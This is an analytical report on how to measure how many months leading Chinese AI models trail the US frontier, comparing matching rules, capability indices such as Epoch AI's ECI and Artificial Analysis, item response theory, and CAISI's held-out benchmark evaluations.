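# Measuring the capability gap between leading US and Chinese AI models

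## What it means to be some months behind

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that American models held the top spot on its capability scale from 2023 to the end of 2025. Analysts usually express the gap as the number of months Chinese models are behind.

Estimates of the gap differ a great deal. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the American frontier on 3 December. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported on 1 May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the best Chinese model it had tested, trailed by about eight months. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 is seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. In July, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026)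 gave three estimates for one Chinese model, Kimi K3, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*: under two months on one index, about five on another, and 11 months from the announcement of the strongest American model to the day China would match it.

Some of this spread is real, because the estimates cover different dates and models. A good part of it arises because analysts use "behind" to mean several different quantities.

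### Basic terms

An AI model here means a program that writes text and computer code and increasingly carries out long tasks by itself. Its behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called parameters, or weights. The developer sets them by training the model, which means running it over enormous amounts of data. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth as much, for R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in 2025. R1 was more capable than GPT-4, so training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

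*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download and run. An open-source model must also come with its training data and code, and few models qualify. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full recipe for its data. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers use it over the internet.

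A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, such as answering science questions or fixing bugs in real software. An index combines the results of several benchmarks into one number. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date, and analysts usually count only models that the public can use.

### Points and months

An invented example shows how the quantities differ. Suppose the leading country releases three models in a year, each the best in the world when it comes out. Alpha comes out on 1 January and scores 100 on some index, Beta on 1 May with 120, and Gamma on 1 September with 140. Also on 1 September, the trailing country releases its best model, Delta, which scores 115.

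The gap in score is 25 points. Some sources report this kind of gap as a percentage, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a figure of around 3 percent. A score gap is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because a point has no fixed value. A gap of 25 points is five months of progress if the leader gains five points a month, but two and a half months if it gains ten. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found an average gap between open-weight and closed models of 8 points, or four months.

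The gap in time has two versions. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader first reached the follower's current level. The leading country reached Delta's level of 115 somewhere between Alpha and Beta, so between eight and four months ago. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level, here 140. It can't be looked up because it depends on the follower's future progress. If Delta's makers gain five points a month, they will need five months. If they gain two and a half, they will need ten, and by then a leader that keeps its pace will be at 190.

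A new release also affects the two versions differently. If the leader unexpectedly releases a model on 2 September that scores 200, the score gap jumps from 25 points to 85, and at five points a month the forward-looking gap jumps from five months to 17. The backward-looking gap hardly changes, because the new model doesn't alter the date on which the leader passed 115. Something similar happened in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. As scaling01 points out, Mythos has no effect on the backward-looking estimate for Kimi K3, because Kimi K3 is nowhere near it. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) gives a similar warning about a June estimate. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best American model at the time was well ahead of both. The backward-looking figure alone is therefore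 of rather little use for judging how large an advantage the United States holds today.

That figure also grows by a day for each day that the follower releases nothing better. Raschka has Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The American model that it matched was the same on both dates.

Most published estimates of the gap describe the past, which is sensible because forecasts can be badly wrong. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the shrinking gap between open and closed models on one popular index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin was half joking, and noted that the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka's count for the best open model was the 93 days given above.

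Forecasts of the gap can also mislead if it is unclear when the count begins. The 11-month figure from scaling01 runs from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to 7 March 2027, when a Chinese model is projected to match it. The wait is less than eight months if counted from Kimi K3's launch in July.

### Matching one model to another

The example left the backward-looking gap at "between eight and four months" because no leading model ever scored exactly 115. This is the normal situation. Developers release models every few weeks or months, each release is a jump, and the follower nearly always lands between two of the leader's steps. An analyst has to pick a rule:

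- Match Delta to the leader's next model below, which is Alpha. The gap is eight months. This tends to overstate it, since the leader passed 115 at some point after Alpha.
- Match Delta to the next model above, which is Beta. The gap is four months. This tends to understate it, because Beta is better than Delta and the leader probably went through 115 on the way there.
- Fit a trend line through the leader's models. The line rises five points a month and crosses 115 on 1 April, so the gap is five months.

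Raschka and yaroslavvb compare the follower with the next model above it. yaroslavvb writes the rule as gap = D − T, where D is the follower's release date and T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. CAISI fits trend lines. scaling01 reports all three answers and prefers trend lines because they treat both sides alike and show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but concedes that they hide real breaks in the trend.

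Analysts who use trend lines generally fit one to the follower's models too and measure the distance between the two lines, so an exceptional model counts for less. If Delta's predecessors were weak enough that the follower's line stood at only 105 on 1 September, the answer would be seven months (the leader's line crossed 105 on 1 February), even though Delta was five months behind. In a real comparison, then, the trend answer need not fall between the other two, and for Kimi K3 it was higher than both.

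When two models' scores are equal or nearly equal, the measured gap depends on how the rule handles ties. Suppose Delta had scored 120, the same as Beta. Under Raschka's rule, Delta would be four months behind, because Beta reached that score on 1 May. Epoch AI's rule for the US-China gap uses the last day on which the leading American model was no better than the Chinese one. That day is 31 August, just before Gamma's release, so the gap nearly disappears. Epoch AI also treats scores within one point of each other as equal, so a score of 118 would put Delta four months behind, while 119.5 would put it level.

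In its comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. This rule gives an average lag of four months. With the same models and test results, the average would be six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be strictly higher.

### Release dates and achievement dates

All of these rules use release dates, but a company may have a capability for months before releasing it. If the leader holds its finished models back for *a* months and the follower for *b* months, the gap between when they achieved the capability is the gap between their release dates plus *a* minus *b*, so equal delays cancel out. For example, if Delta is four months behind Beta by release date, but Beta waited three months to release and Delta waited one, Delta is actually six months behind.

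Outsiders rarely know *a* or *b*, but they can sometimes see part of the delay. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a Chinese model that matches o3 is nearly four months further behind if the lag is counted from the announcement rather than the release.

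Open-weight models can have two release dates, one for the online service and one for the weights. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as an online service on Friday 23 October, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, and promised the weights by 4 November in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Raschka uses the date for the weights and gets a gap of 64 days; using the launch date gives 52. The launch date seems better for comparing countries, since Raschka dates the closed American models from the day they became publicly available.

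### Country and access

Raschka's comparison sorts models first by whether they are open or closed, and then by country. It serves as an estimate for China because, as Epoch AI observes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the frontier American ones are closed. Both countries have exceptions. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, only as a service. Amazon has released the weights of its Ergo model, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) describes Nvidia's growing family of open models, Nemotron.

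Comparing open with closed models makes China look further behind than it is if its best model is closed, and closer than it is if the best open model is American. In July 2024 the most prominent open model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Raschka puts it 71 days behind the closed frontier at its release, but that figure doesn't measure China's lag. Epoch AI's long-run average lag is about three months for open models behind closed ones from January 2023 to October 2025, and seven months for China behind the United States over nearly the same period, although different matching rules may explain part of the difference.

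By December 2026 the open-closed gap and the US-China gap had moved close together. The best open American model, Ergo, was 177 days behind on Raschka's count, far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. An open-closed figure from that month therefore also measures China's gap, unless some closed Chinese model is better than Kimi.

### The main models, 2023 to 2026

When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, Willison (2026) compared it with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, four American models then at or near the top. By 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led Raschka's ranking.

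| Model | Developer | Country | Release date | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | US | 14 March 2023 | Closed |
| o1 | OpenAI | US | 12 September 2024 (preview version) | Closed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | China | 26 December 2024 | Open |
| R1 | DeepSeek | China | 20 January 2025 | Open |
| o3 | OpenAI | US | 16 April 2025 (announced 20 December 2024) | Closed |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | US | 7 August 2025 | Closed |
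| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | China | 6 November 2025 | Open |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | US | 7 April 2026 (limited release) | Closed |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | April 2026 | Open |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | US | 9 June 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | China | 16 July 2026 (weights later that month) | Open |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | US | 1 September 2026 | Closed |
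| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | US | By 23 October 2026 | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | US | By 23 October 2026 | Closed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | US | By 23 October 2026 | Closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | China | 23 October 2026 (weights 4 November) | Open |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | US | November 2026 | Closed |

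## Estimates from indices that combine many benchmarks

A single benchmark can distinguish between models for only a limited time, because nearly every model fails it when it is new and the best models eventually score close to 100 percent. Comparing two countries' models over several years therefore requires a scale that combines many benchmarks. Most published estimates of the gap use either the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI fits with a statistical method from educational testing, or the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average for which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis chooses the weights. For Kimi K3 in July 2026, the estimated gap was about five months on the ECI and about six weeks on the Artificial Analysis index.

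### Item response theory

School examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers. A mark of 70 percent means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the paper was. Item response theory estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. CAISI uses its simplest form, with AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

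p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50 percent. The chance is 73 percent if ability is one unit higher than difficulty, 88 percent if it is two units higher, and 27 percent if it is one unit lower.

Abilities (θ) and difficulties (δ) can't be observed directly, so the analyst uses a computer to find the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as the tests they take overlap. Suppose model A solves 50 percent of test X and model B solves 73 percent, while on test Y model B solves 50 percent and model C solves 73 percent. If the tasks within each test are equally hard, B is one unit above A and C is one unit above B. C is then two units above A and should solve 88 percent of test X, which it hasn't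 taken.

The units are easier to understand as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The formula rearranges to odds = e^(θ − δ), so θ − δ is the natural logarithm of the odds, or logit. One extra unit of ability multiplies the odds on every task by e, about 2.7. CAISI converts these units into points like those of chess ratings, where a 400-point increase multiplies the odds by ten. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so one unit equals 400 / 2.3, or about 174 points. A 200-point increase roughly triples the odds.

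CAISI rates GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag by plotting such ratings against release dates.

### How Epoch AI builds its index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, applies the same idea to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The index draws on 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, which also discloses that Google DeepMind funded the paper. (Epoch AI has full rights over the index itself.) The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* has one extra term:

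expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, describes how sharply the benchmark separates models whose capability is close to its difficulty. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while one with an ECI of 150 should score 59 and 72 percent. Raising a score from 20 to 80 percent takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

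Unlike a CAISI point, an ECI point doesn't change the odds of success by a fixed factor, because benchmarks have different slopes. Ten ECI points roughly double the odds on WeirdML and multiply them by eight on ARC-AGI. The slopes also act partly as weights, since a steep benchmark with little noise has more influence on the scores of models near its level. The data determine which benchmarks have this influence.

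The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so the scale needs fixed points. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score can change when Epoch AI refits the statistical model to new results, so scores from different editions of the index are not directly comparable. For example, in October 2025 Epoch AI described a gap of seven points as similar to the one between o3 and GPT-5, but by September 2026 those two models were only three points apart.

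### The ECI gap between the United States and China

Epoch AI applies its matching rule, with the one-point tolerance, to the best Chinese score on each day and averages the results to get its figure of seven months for 2023 to 2025.

The longest gap was 14 months. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model matched it until May 2024. Over that time, the measured gap grew by a day every day, reaching nearly ten months on 1 January 2024 and more than 13 months by the end of April. The average for the whole period weights every day equally, so this one long gap raises it.

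Another reason for the long wait is that American models hardly improved during that year. On Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, GPT-4 has 126.2 and Claude 3 Opus, the best American model almost a year later, has 126.5. When the frontier is that flat, a deficit of a point or two can amount to a year. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scores 1.6 points below GPT-4. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first models trained to reason at length before answering, and at that pace a gain of 1.6 points takes about six weeks. Missing data may also have lengthened the wait. Alibaba released Qwen1.5-72B in February 2024, but it has no ECI score, so it couldn't be counted as matching any American model.

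Epoch AI's country estimate uses data up to December 2025, when no Chinese model had passed o3. Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, and other Chinese models have since passed several American models newer than o3. The table uses the September 2026 scores.

| American model | Release date | ECI | First Chinese model to score higher | Release date | ECI | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 148.2 | 9.4 months |
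| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 150.9 | 8.0 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.0 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 7.1 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 months |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | None by 1 September 2026 | | | At least 5.9 months |

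Applying Epoch AI's daily rule to these newer scores gives an average gap of about six months from 1 January to 1 September 2026, with a range of 4.4 to 7.8 months. This is a month less than the old average, but the old average includes the time Chinese models took to match GPT-4, so the gap on this index has probably narrowed only modestly.

The rule's estimate can also change sharply from one day to the next. On 30 March 2026 it was at its high of 7.8 months. The next day Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored only 1.2 points more than the previous Chinese best, and the estimate dropped to 4.4 months. The small gain had brought GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which led the index from August to November 2025, within the one-point tolerance. A single day's figure can therefore be off by months in either direction, so the average is a much safer guide.

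### Why eight points can mean four months

Epoch AI has also measured the lag of open models behind closed ones. For its October 2025 estimate, which had a headline figure of three months, it measured the time between the two groups reaching each level of the index. The average was 3.5 months, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and the gap in score was seven points, with an interval of zero to 14. A gap of zero is plausible, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model in mid-2024. For its May 2026 estimate of four months and eight points, Epoch AI instead measured the gap on each day, and the interval for the score gap was seven to 11 points.

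These last two numbers look inconsistent, because at 14 points a year, eight points should take almost seven months. Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for catching up. Epoch AI generates many alternative versions of the index by resampling the benchmark results, and an open model only has to come out ahead in 5 percent of them, so it can qualify with a clearly lower score. Under the strict rule, the lag is six months, which is close to what the frontier's pace implies. The lenient rule therefore shortens the measured lag by about two months, equivalent to a little over two points. The rest of the discrepancy could easily be due to scores rising in jumps when new models are released, and to the frontier rising faster than its long-run pace in early 2026.

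Six months seems the better central estimate of the gap. The lenient rule always resolves uncertainty in the follower's favour. A model tested on few benchmarks has an uncertain score, which makes it more likely to count as having caught up with a better model. The rule therefore measures only how recent a closed model has to be before the evidence can show that it is ahead.

The gap between open and closed models had shrunk by 1 September 2026, when Mozilla put it at five ECI points, the difference between Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3. At the usual pace of progress, that equals a little over four months, even without applying a lenient rule.

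### The Artificial Analysis index

Artificial Analysis' index is simpler. *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* describes it as a composite of nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. A model's score is the weighted average of its results, on a scale from 0 to 100. scaling01 calculates that tests of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) and fairly short coding problems make up 58 percent of the weight.

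That weighting can decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher. A model that scores ten points higher than a rival on all the agent and coding tests and ten points lower on everything else ends up 1.6 points ahead overall. For comparison, the top three models had 60, 59 and 57 points in July 2026. The average also ignores difficulty, so a point gained on an easy test counts as much as one gained on a very hard test with the same weight. scaling01 concludes that the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability, and that its rankings match users' experience quite well.

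Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time, and scores from different versions are not comparable, so combining them into a single time series gives the wrong gap. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), dated 30 April, lists GPT-5.5 first with 60 and Kimi K2.6 with 54. In July, Kimi K3 ranked third with 57, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 must therefore have scored no more than 57 by then, although the model had not changed.

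### Kimi K3 on both indices

The Chinese model Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, scored between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis' index. Those two American models were then 37 and 49 days old, so scaling01 estimated the gap at 1.2 to 1.6 months. Trend lines for the two countries give a gap of 2.9 months.

Before Epoch AI published an ECI for Kimi K3, scaling01 calculated a preliminary one of 155.5 from the available benchmark results. That put the model 4.4 to 5.3 months behind US models, or 6.1 months by trend lines. Epoch AI's own score is 157.3. The range of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds because this score is also between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Interpolating between those two models gives 4.9 months, and Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier passed 157.3 about 5.1 months before Kimi K3's release. The higher score would presumably reduce the 6.1-month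 estimate slightly.

Artificial Analysis' index and the ECI disagree more about the American models around Kimi K3 than about Kimi K3 itself. scaling01 also worked out a formula for converting Artificial Analysis scores into ECIs, which predicted 158.3 for Kimi K3, only a point above the score that Epoch AI later gave it. But two American models were ahead of Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis' index at its launch, compared with seven on the ECI, including GPT-5.4 Pro from March and GPT-5.5 from April.

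There seem to be two reasons. Epoch AI counts OpenAI's "Pro" models, which are slower and more expensive versions of its standard ones. Artificial Analysis probably doesn't, since its April ranking put GPT-5.5 first even though GPT-5.5 Pro came out the same day and scores three points higher on the ECI. Without the Pro models, Kimi K3 would be between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the ECI, and 2.8 to 4.4 months behind.

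The choice of tests probably accounts for most of the rest. Models have recently improved very quickly at agent tasks and coding. On an index that gives those tasks more weight, American models only a few months old therefore score well below the latest releases, and a new Chinese model's score is closest to those of the latest releases. The ECI also includes tests on which Kimi K3 did much worse. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

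A company choosing a coding assistant in July 2026 could reasonably have treated the gap as a month or two. For comparing the two countries' overall technical level, the ECI's estimate of five months is more informative. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* gave an estimate between these, suggesting that Kimi K3's release had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine.

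### The reading for December 2026

Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December is based on Artificial Analysis scores. That date is 93 days after 1 September, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1. The figure of 177 days for Amazon's Ergo is counted from 9 June, when Claude Fable 5 was released.

Much of the difference between Kimi K3's six-week gap and the three-month gap is time that has passed since the release. On the day each model went online, its gap to the next American model above it was 37 days for Kimi K3 and 52 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the two versions of the index are similar enough to compare, China's best model was slightly further behind at release in October than in July.

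Raschka's figure probably understates the gap in general ability. It comes from the Artificial Analysis index, on which Chinese models look closer than on the ECI, and it uses the matching rule that tends to give shorter gaps. Under that rule, Kimi K3's gap was about three months longer on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. If the same difference applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was around six months behind on the ECI in early December. This is a guess until Epoch AI scores the model, since the September data predate it.

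### How precise the estimates are

Epoch AI publishes a 90 percent interval for each score, and these intervals are wide compared with the gap. Kimi K3's interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The American trend line passed the lower value in early December 2025 and the upper one in mid-April 2026, so Kimi K3 could have been 3.1 to 7.3 months behind at its launch. Intervals are much wider for models with few results. The one for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max spans 17 points, which is more than a year of progress at the frontier.

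The American scores are uncertain too, but adding their errors to those of the Chinese scores would overstate the uncertainty in the gap. If a benchmark is easier than Epoch AI's fit implies, the scores of all the models tested on it change together, and the difference between them changes less. The May 2026 estimate therefore compares the two models within each resampled version of the index. The ECI estimate is uncertain by a couple of months either way, which is precise enough to rule out that Kimi K3 was level with the American frontier or a year behind it, but not to tell whether the gap was four months or six.

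### Whether one number can stand for ability

The intervals depend on the assumption that there is a single ability to measure, and there is decent evidence for one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and still 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds, so a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too.

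However, correlations like these come largely from the big differences between weak and strong models. The few models near the frontier have similar general ability, so their ranking depends more on particular strengths. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore gives each model four abilities instead of one. It cites an analysis in which Epoch AI found a second pattern in benchmark scores and named it "Claudiness", after Anthropic's models. If American and Chinese models have different profiles, any single figure for the gap depends partly on the mix of tests. This affects the ECI less than it affects an average with hand-picked weights, but the ECI still depends on the choice of its 41 benchmarks.

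*General capability* argues that ECI points, like IQ points, get their spacing from the statistical model, so the step from 130 to 140 isn't necessarily as large as the step from 150 to 160. This is a serious problem for gaps measured in points and for trend lines, whose slope depends on the spacing. It matters much less for a backward-looking gap that comes from matching one model to another. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models, so the date on which an American model first scored higher than Kimi K3 stays the same.

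Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) instead of using a continuous scale, because each benchmark belongs to a particular period. They pick benchmarks for each era and measure how long open models took to match the era's first closed model. This took 8.5 months in the reasoning era and 4.8 months in the agent era, and they conclude that the catch-up time halves with every era.

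For the latest era, the ECI gives a lag similar to the one Cloutier and colleagues found. A Chinese model passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.4 months on the ECI, compared with 4.8 months in their analysis. But the ECI does not show the lag halving between the last two eras. In the reasoning era, Cloutier and colleagues have an updated R1 matching OpenAI's o1-preview in May 2025, whereas on the ECI the original R1 was already ahead in January, after about four months. The halving also depends on which model opens an era. By their own count, a Chinese model took six months to catch up with GPT-5.2, which was released 17 days after Opus 4.5.

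The composite by Cloutier and colleagues ranks Kimi K3 above Claude Fable 5, but they still prefer Fable for their daily work. This is partly because of the software around Fable and partly because developers can train their models on tasks that closely mimic public benchmarks. Epoch AI worries that its own estimate may understate the gap because it uses public results, and open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks.

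## Results on tests the developers had not seen

Public results can make a model look better than it is. DeepSeek's own scores for V4 Pro put it level with American models about two months old. CAISI, whose tests included some that DeepSeek couldn't have seen, put it level with one eight months old. Chinese models have generally done worse on held-out tests, whose tasks the tester keeps from developers and the public. It is not clear how much of this is because the tasks were unseen, since held-out tests also tend to be harder and to cover different skills.

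### How published scores can shrink the gap

Contamination is the presence of test tasks, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, since developers train on much of the public internet and popular benchmarks circulate there. Suppose the leader scores 75 percent on a benchmark and the follower would score 60 without contamination. If the follower has memorised the answers to a quarter of the tasks, it gets all of those right and 60 percent of the rest, for a total of 70 percent. The gap falls from 15 points to five. If the leader has been gaining 2.5 points a month, the follower appears to be two months behind instead of six.

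A developer can also train for a known test without seeing the answers. In SWE-Bench Verified, for example, models must fix bugs from 12 popular software projects. A developer could generate thousands of similar bugs and train a model on them. The model would get better at fixing such bugs, but its score would overstate its general programming ability.

The simplest way for a developer to make a model look stronger is to choose which scores to publish. Suppose a model trails a rival by an average of five points across 40 benchmarks, and the gaps follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. If the developer publishes only the 20 best comparisons, the model appears to lead by an average of about three points, even though every published score is accurate.

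American developers can do all of these things too. The measured gap shrinks only if Chinese developers gain more from them.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two of the benchmarks were held out. One was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which a few third parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own test, in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. The table gives the percentage scores.

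| Domain | Benchmark | Held out | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | No | 71 | 46 | 32 | 39 |
| Software | PortBench | Yes | 78 | 60 | 44 | 34 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | No | 81 | 79 | 74 | 7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | Yes | 79 | 63 | 46 | 33 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | No | 96 | 91 | 90 | 6 |
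| Science | FrontierScience | No | 79 | 72 | 74 | 5 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | No | 100 | 92 | 97 | 3 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | No | 99 | 94 | 96 | 3 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | No | 96 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

V4 Pro is 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on three tests and at most seven points behind on the other six. Some of the small gaps are partly due to a ceiling effect. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96, a six-point gap that means V4 Pro got two and a half times as many questions wrong. Both models solve nearly all the school competition problems in the three mathematics tests, so those tests can hardly separate them.

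CAISI combined the results using item response theory, weighting each domain equally and each benchmark equally within its domain. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test among the nine benchmarks, can therefore count as much as all three mathematics tests combined. GPT-5.5 finished 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which corresponds to the 14-to-1 odds ratio described earlier.

The 14-to-1 ratio is much larger than any calculated from the raw scores. On PortBench, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 78 to 22 and V4 Pro's are 44 to 56, a ratio of 4.5. The ratio is about five on CTF-Archive and lower on the rest, except OTIS-AIME, where GPT-5.5 made no mistakes. The raw ratios are smaller because a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones, while the 14-to-1 ratio applies to one task at a time. For example, on a test of ten tasks, both models might always solve four and never solve another four. If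 V4 Pro solved each of the last two half the time and GPT-5.5 solved each 93 percent of the time, the ratio of their odds on those tasks would be about 14. Their overall scores would be 50 and 59 percent, and the ratio of their overall odds would be 1.4.

CAISI gives a 95 percent margin of 28 points on each of the two ratings. If the errors are independent, the true ratio is probably between 11 and 18. The American frontier rose those 460 points in about eight months, from GPT-5, which was roughly at V4 Pro's level, to GPT-5.5. That is over 50 points a month, so an error of 28 points would change the estimated gap by about two weeks, far less than the choice of tests can.

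CAISI also limited how much text a model could use on the software and hacking tests, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The budget was a million weighted tokens for PortBench and CTF-Archive and half a million for SWE-Bench Verified. Output counts in full, new input at 23 percent, and total input, including everything the model rereads at each step, at 2 percent. A model that writes 400,000 tokens, takes in a million new ones and reads 18.5 million in total uses the full million. A model fails any task it would need a larger budget to solve. That seems reasonable when users pay by the token, but it means the gap includes differences in efficiency.

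### The developers' own scores

CAISI inferred the two-month figure for V4 Pro from DeepSeek's technical report, where its results are similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On CAISI's scale, Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a task are about three times as high.

The three tests with wide gaps don't appear in DeepSeek's report. CAISI's separate chart of them is itself selective, since it shows only tests on which V4 Pro lags. The eight-month estimate doesn't have this problem because it uses the whole suite.

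The ECI, which relies on public results, doesn't support a two-month gap either. No Chinese model released before 19 May 2026 scored above Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, which suggests that V4 Pro was at least five months behind when it came out in April. This broad set of public tests gives an estimate closer to CAISI's than to DeepSeek's. That suggests the selection of tests, more than contamination, is the main reason DeepSeek's figures look so good.

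Moonshot AI published 35 benchmark results for Kimi K3 in July 2026. By scaling01's count, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Twelve test vision, 12 test agents, eight test coding, and three test knowledge and reasoning. scaling01 notes that the list has no tests of hacking, biology, chemistry, long documents or serious mathematics, and no results on how many tokens the model needs.

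Outsiders found Kimi K3 weak in two of the areas missing from Moonshot AI's own tests. It did poorly on Epoch AI's FrontierMath. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI (2026), found it significantly below the best American models in hacking. Moonshot AI may simply have picked tests that matter to its customers, and some of its coding tests are demanding. scaling01 accepts that Kimi K3 was comparable to the leading American models in coding, but not that it was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

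### CAISI's other evaluations

CAISI's first evaluation of Chinese models, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. CAISI found that the best American model outperformed DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

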